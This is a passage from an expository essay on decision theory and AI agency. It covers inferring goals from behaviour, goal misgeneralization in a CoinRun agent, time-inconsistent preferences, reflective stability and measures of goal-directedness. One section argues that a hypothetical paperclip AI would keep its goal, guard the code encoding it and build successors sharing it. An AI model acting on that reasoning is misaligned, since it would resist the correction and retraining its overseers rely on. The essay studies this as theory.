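We could tell the two workers apart by asking about cases where the probability is fixed. Suppose a fair coin would decide whether the firm closed, and each worker had to choose between $100 if it closed and $150 if it survived. The first worker would take the $100, since 0.5 × 2 × 100 = 100 is more than 0.5 × 1 × 150 = 75. The second would take the $150. *State-Dependent Utilities* uses imaginary acts of this kind, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the state and the prize, to derive a unique utility function for each state. But nobody can make a firm's survival depend on a coin toss for a study, so we have to rely on what people say they would choose, as with Dreier's question to Maurice about staying at home.

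### Goals and planning errors

Savage's agents always choose the best act given their own beliefs and goals. People forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so an observer also has to work out which of their actions were mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied the most favourable form of this problem, where the observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation.

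They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the person's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. For example, suppose a chess player usually wins. We could explain this in at least four ways:

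- She wants to win and plans well.
- She wants to lose, and always picks the move that a good planner would pick in order to win.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these moves whatever her goal is.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each move she in fact makes and 0 for any other, and always takes the largest immediate reward.

The last explanation is the construction used in the emptiness objection. Most people would dismiss all but the first as contrived. Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't work here. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

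The shortest explanation that fits the player's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function. If we apply the planner to the reward function, we get her full list of moves, which takes only a few more lines of code. With a few more lines, we can turn that list into either of the last two explanations, so both are at most slightly longer than the shortest one. The second explanation is about as long as the first, because we only have to reverse the sign of the reward function and tell the planner to reverse it back. Even if a sensible explanation were the shortest, a preference for simplicity would therefore give us little reason to choose it over its exact opposite.

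Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the contrived ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. The Allais choices are an error if Savage's second thoughts were correct, but they express the person's goals if Buchak is right.

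The proof depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. It also doesn't show that we can never learn what people want. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. An AI that learned human goals from behaviour would need similar assumptions, and couldn't get them from the behaviour itself. Without them, whatever the AI did, it would fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible margin under some reward function that fitted the behaviour.

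### What we can learn about an agent that plans perfectly

The problem is much easier if we assume that the agent makes no mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two other sources of ambiguity in it, which Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished in 2016.

The first is harmless. As with utilities, we can rescale the rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

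The second kind of ambiguity arises because an environment may not offer choices that distinguish between the agent's possible goals. Suppose a robot always goes to a room that contains both a charger and a window. It might want either. If we move the charger to another room, the robot's choice of room will show us which. Amin and Singh show that we can resolve all ambiguity of this kind by observing the agent in enough different environments. In their setting, each reward depends on the agent's situation and not on how it got there.

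If rewards can also depend on moves between situations, some ambiguity remains even then. Suppose we give the robot 10 points each time it enters a certain room and take away 10 each time it leaves. Any route that starts and ends outside the room has the same total as before, so the robot has no reason to change its route. We can find out how the robot ranks whole routes, but not how the reward is spread over the steps. This ambiguity doesn't matter much if we only want to know where the robot is steering.

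Changing the environment doesn't help an observer infer the goals of a person who makes planning errors, because the person can make the same errors in every environment. For example, a chess player who wants to lose but mistakenly chooses winning moves would keep winning in every tournament.

### Recovering beliefs from known goals

If we know what an agent is trying to do, we can infer its beliefs from its choices. Levine gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose treatment A can only cure patients who have the condition, and treatment B can only cure those who don't. We tell the agent what proportion of patients have the condition, vary that proportion, and find that the agent switches from B to A when it reaches 40%.

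If the agent cares only about cures, it must think at that point that 0.4 × (A's cure rate) = 0.6 × (B's cure rate), so it believes A is 1.5 times as effective in the patients it can help. But if we don't know the agent's goal, we can't rule out that it believes the treatments are equally effective and values a cure by A 1.5 times as much, perhaps because B leaves scars.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, used a similar method to prove a theorem about any agent that can achieve a wide range of goals. They make the following assumptions:

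- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The rules of the environment don't change, and the agent can see which state it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random.
- We can give the agent any goal made up of at most n steps, including a choice between two such series of steps. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

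The last assumption is about competence. The agent doesn't have to satisfy the axioms of decision theory or have any particular design.

A robot that can push a stiff door illustrates the method. The door opens 35% of the time. We give the robot a goal, which it achieves if it presses a left button and the door then opens at most k times in 20 pushes, or if it presses a right button and the door then opens more than k times.

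| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% |
| 6 | 42% | 58% |
| 7 | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | 76% | 24% |

The robot does best by pressing the button for the more likely result. If it does so every time, it presses right when k is 6 and left when k is 7, and we can estimate without watching the door that it opens 35% of the time. Now suppose the robot is only good enough to achieve half the best possible chance of success. It might press either button when k is 6 or 7, but it has to press right when k is 5 and left when k is 8. We would still know that the door opens between about 30% and 40% of the time.

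By repeating this for every action in every state, we can recover the probability P of each possible result. The error in each estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, if an agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the probability estimated from its behaviour is off by at most 0.07. The estimate is just as accurate for an agent whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible, if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps. Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can train an agent to pursue long-term goals in general without it learning how its environment works. They also showed that an agent that only needs to bring about immediate results is an exception, because it can do as well as possible without its behaviour containing any information about these probabilities.

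They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. But the average error was low, and it fell as the goals got longer, roughly as the theorem predicts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. For the theorem to apply, these agents have to achieve more than half the best possible chance of success, because an agent that always tossed a coin to choose a button would achieve half of it while knowing nothing about the door. The paper also covers agents that can't see which state they are in. Such an agent can still succeed as often as any other agent could, because the goals have no deadline and it can wander at random after the first choice, though it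 might not notice when it succeeds. It only needs to know which button to press. If the goals referred to what the agent sees instead of the true state, it could do as well as possible without knowing the hidden facts.

Richens and colleagues place their result beside two older methods, so that each method uses two of the three things to find the third:

| Known | Inferred | Method |
|---|---|---|
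| Goal and world | Behaviour | Planning |
| Behaviour and world | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Behaviour and goal | World | Extracting a world model |

Unlike Savage's theorem, the theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that an agent must have information about its real environment if it achieves hundreds of different goals. We can fit probabilities and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random, so fitting them doesn't show that the agent knows anything. The new theorem doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it plans, since it only concerns information in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own picture of the world, which may be wrong. The same method then recovers that picture, so we can infer the agent's beliefs if we know its goals.

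### Two goals that agree in training

People who build an AI system can't be sure of its goal just because they chose its reward. Levine notes that an agent trained with a reward function often doesn't pursue that reward afterwards, especially when its surroundings change. This is called goal misgeneralization, and Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known experiments on it in 2022.

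Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the agent often ran past it to the far right.

The goals "get the coin" and "get to the far right" led to the same behaviour at every training level, so nobody could have used the agent's training record, however long, to distinguish them. When the coin was moved, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but it headed for the wrong place.

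Moving the coin is the same kind of test as moving the robot's charger. It rules out an agent that wants the coin and plans well, but not one that wants the coin and can't recognize it anywhere else. "Get to the far right" is the more useful description because it lets us predict the agent's route through new levels. The designers could run this test only because they had thought of the second goal. A more complicated agent's training may fit many goals that nobody has thought to separate.

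### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate goals and planning errors together. They had three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, play games lasting up to five rounds with a scripted partner. In each round, a model decided how many tokens to contribute to a public good, pay towards preventing a shared loss, or invest in exploiting a common resource.

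In the public goods game, for example, each contributed token might return 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner. Suppose the partner copies whatever the model did in the previous round. A selfish model that plans ahead will contribute, because it loses 0.4 tokens now and gains 0.8 in the next round. A generous model that never plans ahead will also contribute, if it cares equally about both players. We can tell them apart in the last round, when the selfish model stops contributing and the generous one continues.

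Abels and colleagues varied the rules, the partner and the number of rounds to create many such contrasts. They described each model's goals by the weight it gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They described its errors by how often it looked only one step ahead, how much it discounted the future, how reliably it chose the better option, how much it tended to repeat itself, and how often it chose at random. They looked for the combinations of goals and errors that best explained each model's choices.

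All three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in separate one-off tasks, but almost none in the games. This difference remained in the final round, when there were no future rounds to plan for, so short-sightedness can't fully explain it.

The researchers also instructed the models to adopt various priorities. The estimated weights broadly matched these instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games, but with large exceptions. When told to care only about the environment, the models gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the game about a shared loss but 0.42 in the game about a common resource.

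Estimating the models' goals and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models had their instructed goals, even when that assumption was combined with an allowance for errors. It also beat estimating goals while assuming perfect planning. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the models pursued their instructed goals perfectly. This is good evidence that the estimates capture something stable about how the models behave.

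The result is weaker evidence that Abels and colleagues separated goals from errors correctly. A model that wanted the opposite of everything and always chose badly would make the same choices. The researchers ruled this out at the start by assuming that models tend to choose what they value more. They also assumed that small errors are more likely than large ones. These assumptions are reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann said that an observer has to bring assumptions of this kind to the data, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish a unique division.

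They also told each model exactly how its partner would behave, so that they didn't have to estimate the model's beliefs about the partner as well. If a model knew nothing about its partner, it might contribute little because it wrongly expected to get nothing back, and the same method could mistake this for selfishness.

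## Whether the direction stays the same over time

Fallenstein's argument concerns a single choice at a single time. Fallenstein ends the essay by asking how an agent should handle a long series of choices, and describes two approaches. The agent could apply decision theory afresh at each moment, predicting its own later choices and taking them into account. Or it could choose the best complete plan once, specifying what it will do in every possible situation, and then keep to it. Fallenstein leaves readers to decide which approach is right, and whether the difference between them matters.

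An expected utility maximizer usually makes the same choices whether it plans them in advance or waits to decide. Suppose a walker can hear a free forecast before she leaves home. If she would plan in advance to take her umbrella only if the forecast predicted rain, she will do the same if she waits for the forecast and then chooses. Each plan's expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible forecast, so the best choice after each forecast is also part of the best plan.

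This works only if what she does after one forecast doesn't affect what she gets after the other. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects that you would have paid after tails. A plan to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, so someone who plans in advance will pay. Someone with the same utility function who chooses afresh after seeing tails will refuse, because paying then gains them nothing.

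The two approaches can also differ for agents who violate Independence. A risk-weighted value is not a sum of separate terms, so the cautious walker's best plan may not be the one she would carry out step by step. The approaches can also differ for an agent that maximizes expected utility at every moment, if its utilities change over time.

### A new utility function every day

Suppose an agent values a future payment at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days). It can have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31.

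| Seen from | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |
| Day 21 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 |
| Day 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |

The agent prefers the $110 before day 21, is indifferent on day 21, and prefers the $100 after that. Neither payment has changed, and the agent has learned nothing new about them. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting.

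Each day, the agent ranks lotteries over these payments by their expected value, so it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and has a utility function. But that function changes over time: in the triangle of lotteries over the two payments and nothing, the agent's arrow turns by about 30 degrees between day 0 and day 30.

A dealer can exploit this. If the agent starts with the $100, it will pay 20 cents on day 0 to swap it for the $110. On day 30, it will pay $10 to swap back. It then has the $100 it started with and has spent $10.20.

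Exponential discounting avoids the reversal. Under this rule, the agent multiplies each payment by a number δ for every day of delay. If δ is 0.99, the $100 is worth 73.97 on day 0 and the $110 is worth 80.55. On day 30, they are worth 100 and 108.90. The later payment is worth 8.9% more on both days, because the agent always waits one day longer for it and each day of waiting reduces its value by the same proportion. As time passes, all future payments grow in value by the same factor, so the agent has the same utility function throughout.

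If the weight on a payment depends only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only rule that prevents reversals for every pair of sums. Weights that depend on the calendar date can also prevent them. Suppose an agent always divides a payment of 100 due on day 30 by 31 and a payment of 110 due on day 31 by 32. It values them at 3.23 and 3.44 every day, so its preference never reverses. A hyperbolic discounter's preference can reverse because it measures the delay from the current day, and the ratio between its two weights changes as the payments get closer.

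This suggests extending Fallenstein's ban on "I" in descriptions of outcomes to phrases like "thirty days from now", which refers to a different date each day. An agent with a lasting direction can care about when things happen, but it needs to be able to specify the time without referring to the present.

### Foreseeing a change of mind

The agent that lost $10.20 failed to predict its own choices. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences would realize on day 0 that it would later swap back, so it wouldn't pay for the first swap. It would keep its money but end up with the $100, although on day 0 it prefers the $110. It would therefore pay up to 21 cents on day 0 for a contract that made the first swap irreversible. On day 30, it would pay up to $45 to get out of that contract.

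A resolute agent swaps on day 0 and waits for the $110 without needing a contract. But on day 30 it has to turn down a payment it values at 100 in favour of one it values at 55. Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's own preferences has some force here, because it isn't obvious why the agent should follow its day-0 preferences rather than its day-30 ones.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats choices of this kind as a problem of aggregating the utilities of a person's different selves. One way to do this is to scale each day's utilities so that receiving nothing gets 0 and the payment the agent prefers that day gets 1. On day 0, the $100 gets 0.94 and the $110 gets 1. On day 30, the $100 gets 1 and the $110 gets 0.55. If both days count equally, the $100 averages 0.97 and the $110 averages 0.78, so the agent should take the $100. It should wait for the $110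 only if day 0 counts more than seven times as much as day 30.

Any fixed set of weights would give the agent a single utility function throughout, and so a lasting direction. But we can't determine the right weights from its preferences on either day. The scale from 0 to 1 is also our own choice, and comparing utilities between two days is as hard as comparing them between two people.

### Reasons to keep one's goals

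An agent may also change its own preferences, and some AI systems may eventually be able to rewrite their goals. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* argues that such a system would normally have a reason not to. Its example is Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Suppose Clippy expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps this goal, and a thousand if it rewrites itself to want staples. The rewritten Clippy would give staples a high utility, but the present Clippy makes the decision and values only paperclips, so it keeps its goal. For the same reason, it has grounds to protect the code that represents the goal and to ensure that any agents it builds share it.

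The argument requires Clippy to understand how its code affects the world. Arbital notes that a less advanced agent might not know what would result from a given change to itself or a given successor. It could then lose its goal by accident while trying to improve itself.

Even if Clippy understands all this, other considerations can outweigh its reason to keep the goal. If someone trustworthy offers to make two million paperclips on condition that Clippy switches its goal to staples, Clippy should accept, because that leads to more paperclips.

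Some agents also have goals that don't favour building successors like themselves. The Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think as it does in that respect. It contrasts maximizers with satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough. A satisficer that approves of any plan it expects to produce at least 1,000 paperclips would approve of building another satisficer, but it would also approve of building a maximizer, since a maximizer should easily produce 1,000. Its successor might therefore not share its modest goal.

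The hyperbolic discounter also has a positive reason to change itself. On day 0, it wants its later self to wait for the $110, so if it could rewrite itself, it would make permanent the weights it gives to each date at that time. It would then have a lasting direction. If it first got the chance on day 15, it would make different weights permanent, so the direction depends on when the agent can first rewrite itself.

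All of this assumes that an agent has definite goals to protect. DragonGod (2023), in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, doubts that humans or other animals have fixed final goals. On this view, values are context-dependent influences on decisions. For example, evolution selected mammals for leaving descendants, but they came to want play and friendship for their own sake. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation. Its evidence also comes from creatures that can't rewrite themselves, so we can infer little from it about agents that can.

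One reader replied that agents will tend to remove conflicts between their values but won't want to become utility maximizers in general, because their existing values would give them reason not to. The reasoning about Clippy supports this, since it implies that an agent whose values depend on context has a reason to keep them that way if it judges every change by its current values. Another reader objected that such agents might still build separate machines that maximize utility, as people may already be doing.

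### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves a theorem using the idea of choosing a successor. In the proof, a scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action the agent could take. All scenarios have the same number of actions and the same finite set of outcomes. In each scenario, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random.

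The proof then imagines a leader who is about to retire:

1. The leader chooses one of several candidates.
2. Chance selects a scenario, with probabilities that don't depend on which candidate got the job.
3. The new leader chooses an action, which leads to a lottery and finally to an outcome.

If we know what a candidate would do in each scenario, we can average the resulting lotteries into a single lottery for that candidate. A leader choosing a successor is therefore choosing from a list of lotteries, as in any other scenario.

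There are two axioms:

- **Consequentialism.** An agent's response depends only on the ordered list of lotteries it faces.
- **Reflective stability.** If some candidate would produce the same lottery as the leader in every scenario, then the leader's choice of successor must produce the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

Consequentialism alone allows strange behaviour. An agent can satisfy it by always taking the first action on the list, or by assigning numbers to outcomes and choosing the action whose average is closest to 12. According to the theorem, an agent satisfies both axioms if and only if it maximizes expected utility and breaks ties in a fixed way.

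The first step is to show that a stable leader never turns down a change in probabilities in one scenario and the opposite change in another. People who make the Allais choices turn down both the step from A ($1 million for certain) to B and the step from D to C, which makes the opposite change in probabilities. Suppose a leader with these preferences has to choose between two candidates in each of the following situations. The percentages are the overall chances of nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

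| What the new leader will face | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of "A or B" and "C or D" | would choose A and D: 45%, 50%, 5% | would choose A and C: 44.5%, 55.5%, 0% |
| Equal chances of "A or B" and C with no alternative | would choose B: 45%, 50%, 5% | would choose A: 44.5%, 55.5%, 0% |

A stable leader must appoint the candidate who would do what the leader would do, which is the first candidate in the top row and the second in the bottom row. But the two rows offer the same lotteries in the same order, so by Consequentialism the leader must respond to both in the same way. So nobody who makes the Allais choices can satisfy both axioms.

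The same reasoning applies to an agent that tosses a coin between two different lotteries. It could have moved from the resulting mixture towards either lottery, so it turns down both a change and its opposite. A stable leader can therefore randomize only between actions that lead to the same lottery.

Next, we collect all the changes in probability that the leader turns down in any scenario. This collection is convex, meaning that it contains any mixture of two changes in it. To show this, we let the job involve either of two scenarios, each with some probability, and add a candidate who would make one change in the first and the other in the second. The leader has to turn this candidate down in favour of one who acts as the leader would.

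If we reverse every change in the collection, we get a second convex collection. The first step of the proof shows that the two collections don't overlap, so the hyperplane separation theorem lets us put a flat boundary between them. With three outcomes, the boundary is a straight line in the plane of the triangle. An arrow at right angles to it, pointing away from the changes that the leader turns down, represents the leader's utility function, and the leader always chooses the lottery furthest along this arrow. Only one arrow fits, because two arrows in different directions would rank some pair of lotteries differently, and the leader couldn't follow both.

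Some changes the leader turns down may lie exactly on the boundary. If so, we can repeat the argument within the boundary to find a second arrow, which breaks ties. With more outcomes, we may need more arrows, up to one fewer than the number of outcomes.

The other half of the theorem is easier to prove. A candidate who makes the same choices as an expected utility maximizer gets the best available lottery in every scenario, so it does at least as well on average as any other candidate. The maximizer can therefore always appoint someone like itself.

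The result fits Fallenstein's view that Continuity is not necessary for a direction, since an agent with several arrows may violate it. It also means we can't explain arbitrary behaviour by supposing that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, because every stable leader has at least one arrow. But the theorem's definition of stability is strict. Suppose a person ordinarily maximizes expected utility and tosses a coin whenever two different lotteries are equally good. She wouldn't mind if her successor always chose the first one, yet she counts as unstable, even though most people would say that her direction hadn't changed.

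### What the theorem assumes about the past

Consequentialism in this sense requires an agent to always respond to the same lotteries in the same way. The hyperbolic discounter violates this axiom even though it cares only about how much money it gets and how soon, because it faces the same two payments on days 0 and 30 and responds differently. The theorem assumes the axiom, so it doesn't prove that a direction has to last. It shows what follows if an agent that satisfies the axiom would also choose a successor like itself.

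The axiom also excludes agents whose choices depend on options they used to have. An agent following the policy in Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, for example, refuses the egg minus a dollar only because it once turned down the egg. Another example is the resolute risk-weighter, who keeps to a plan she wouldn't adopt if she were starting again. The theorem doesn't apply to either agent, so it can't show that they lack a consistent direction.

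The parent who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets the car has a similar problem. When the coin lands in favour of the younger child, the parent has the same options as before: give the car to either child or toss again. If only the future mattered to her, she would toss again every time and never give the car away. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that such preferences violate one of two assumptions. Either the parent lets something irrelevant to her own values determine her choice, or she considers more than the future.

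We might try to satisfy Consequentialism by including the past in the outcomes, as Fallenstein does for this parent. But the proof has to be able to put any outcome on any list, and "the album, after turning down the egg" can't be the result of an action for someone who never had a chance to own the egg. Schwarz raises the same difficulty for money pumps, which need the same outcome to occur at several points in a series of choices. He responds by testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money. If a rule makes this agent lose money it could have kept, he takes that as evidence against using the rule, whatever an agent's goals. This avoids the difficulty, but it assumes that one rule is right for all agents.

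Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, show why someone might reasonably care about an option after declining it. In one of their examples, a physician chooses a treatment based partly on clinical judgment she can't fully document. Later, when everyone knows what was wrong with the patient, people may ask why she didn't choose the treatment that would have worked best.

For example, suppose a standard treatment has a value of 0.6 for every patient, while a new drug has a value of 1 for 30% of patients and 0 for the rest. If the physician can't tell which patients the drug would help, she will use the standard treatment whether or not the drug is available. But if the drug is available, she will look negligent in the 30% of cases where it would have been better. She may therefore prefer not to have the drug as an option, even though her patients' prospects are the same without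 it. Outcomes that record only the patient's health leave out her concern about looking negligent.

The theorem also assumes that the choice of successor doesn't affect which scenario comes up, which is often false. A country might appoint a general with a reputation for retaliating because this makes an attack less likely, even if its present leader wouldn't retaliate. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, since what you would do after tails affects what you get after heads.

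An agent that violates Consequentialism can still want its successors to be like itself. Suppose the owner of the album once turned down the egg and leaves a note saying so when it retires. A successor with the same policy would read the note and keep refusing the egg less a dollar. The policy would last as long as each owner passed on the note.

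## Measuring how strongly an agent steers toward a goal

An agent that keeps the same goal for years may still make little progress towards it. If a grandmaster and a beginner both always prefer a higher chance of winning at chess, the same utility function represents them, so we can't tell from it which of them will win. Doubling the beginner's utilities lengthens her arrow in the space of lotteries but doesn't improve her play. To measure how strongly an agent steers, we have to compare its results or behaviour with a baseline, such as what would happen by chance.

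### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, compares the outcome an agent achieves with all the outcomes that were possible. We count the outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it got. Its optimization power in bits is

−log₂(number of outcomes at least as good / number of possible outcomes).

If the agent gets the best of 1,024 outcomes, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1 in 1,024 and its power is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it gets the second best of eight, the share is a quarter and its power is 2 bits. Each extra bit means the share is half as large.

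This calculation treats all outcomes as equally likely by chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses the probability that the outcome would have been at least as good by default, for example if the agent had done nothing. The default can be hard to specify. One reader of that essay observed that getting a taco is much easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a good default would have to reflect this.

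We also need to know an agent's preferences to calculate its power. An agent that ends up with the worst of 1,024 outcomes has a power of 0 bits, but if we had its preferences backwards, we would credit it with 10. With enough freedom to choose the preferences, we can find optimization anywhere. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets a jumbled string of heads and tails, we could assume that a mind wanted exactly that string and credit it with 30 bits of power.

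Yudkowsky's test for such cases is whether assuming a goal shortens our description of events. Fernandez later used the same idea to define goal-directed behaviour. Writing down the string as a goal takes 30 bits and saves only the 30 bits needed to record the tosses, so the description gets no shorter. Assuming a goal helps most when we can't predict an agent's individual steps but can predict where it will end up, as when a strong chess player faces a weak one.

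Whether a high score is evidence of an optimizer depends on how likely that score is with an optimizer as well as without one. Another reader pointed out that if any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one, even though chance would produce a result that good only one time in 1,024.

The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If Paris, Rome and the village are equally likely by default, an agent that reaches Rome gets log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits, whether Rome is almost as good as Paris or barely better than the village. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a version based on utility but rejects it because it is so sensitive to the worst outcome. This version measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome's. It then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes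 at least as good as the one achieved, and the score is −log₂ of that share. If Paris, Rome and the village have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, reaching Paris gets 0.68 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that has a utility of −100 and can never happen raises the score to 1.58 bits.

### Goals as predictions

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a particular code. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to likelier states. If a model assigns a state probability p, the ideal description of that state takes −log₂ p bits.

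To turn a utility function u into a model, we choose any positive number k and give each outcome o the probability

P(o) = 2^(k × u(o)) / Σ 2^(k × u(o′)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o′. With k = 5, the holiday example becomes:

| | Utility | Probability in the model | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 32/41 = 78% | 0.36 |
| Rome | 0.6 | 8/41 = 20% | 2.36 |
| Village | 0 | 1/41 = 2% | 5.36 |

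The agent was indifferent between Rome and a 60:40 gamble between Paris and the village. The gamble needs an average of 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 5.36 = 2.36 bits, the same as Rome. Of any two lotteries, the one with the higher expected utility needs fewer bits on average.

Wentworth describes such an agent as trying to make the world look like the model. The agent still prefers Paris for certain to a lottery with exactly the model's probabilities, including a 78% chance of Paris, because the certain outcome needs only 0.36 bits and the lottery needs 0.87 on average. The average number of bits is the sum of the lottery's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is, and its divergence from the model. The agent can reduce either. It does best by matching the model as closely as possible only if it can't change the entropy.

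These bits do not measure the strength of steering. If we set k to 10 instead of 5, the gap between Paris and the village grows from 5 bits to 10, but the agent's preferences stay the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the bits are just relabelled units of utility. The translation also needs a finite set of outcomes, or at least a finite sum, so there is no such model if, for example, infinitely many outcomes are equally good.

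Levine reaches the same translation from a tradition in neuroscience in which an agent is a predictor that acts to make its predictions come true. The agent's goal is a probability distribution g over what it will observe. For example, an agent that gives nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. Minimizing this kind of surprise is the same as maximizing total utility over time, where each observation x has utility log g(x). Any bounded utility function over observations can take this form.

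But these agents also value information for its own sake, which has no counterpart in the utility function. An expected utility maximizer gains nothing from a forecast that couldn't change what she does, such as the one that was right 60% of the time, but an active predictor would still prefer to hear it because it reduces her uncertainty about the weather. Levine describes this preference as an easier substitute for working out in advance which information will be useful.

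### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a proposed utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes three steps:

1. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except its goal and its competence.
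2. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the agent actually does.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the agent's actions, and subtract the result we would get by treating all actions as equally likely.

For a single decision, the policies in step 1 choose each action a with probability proportional to exp(β × EU(a)), where β represents competence. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β rises, it chooses the best action more reliably.

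The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and the proposed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best value of β is ln 2, because the policy then gives the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats).

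| Chance of heading for the cheese | Best β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0.69 |

The score doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. If we double them, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. If we fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average logarithm for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, and the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its behavior was the same.

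The table also shows that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. The measure therefore identifies the axis along which an agent steers, but not the direction. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident, since a mouse that never finds the cheese is also behaving systematically. They note that we could make the score negative for an agent that does worse than chance. The sign of β also gives us the direction.

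MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of steering. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that assigned value only to those squares predicted its route better than its actual reward did.

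The measure can't always distinguish what an agent ultimately wants from what it wants as a means to that end. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will seem at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. This also lets us detect long-term goals without waiting for the result.

The result also depends on which variables the utility function may include. If it can include the agent's own actions, every agent that doesn't choose at random gets the maximum score, for the same reason that underlies the emptiness objection. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude actions, and they warn that we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is about the text it writes. If we leave out the variable the agent cares about, the agent's score may be misleadingly low.

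### Agents and devices

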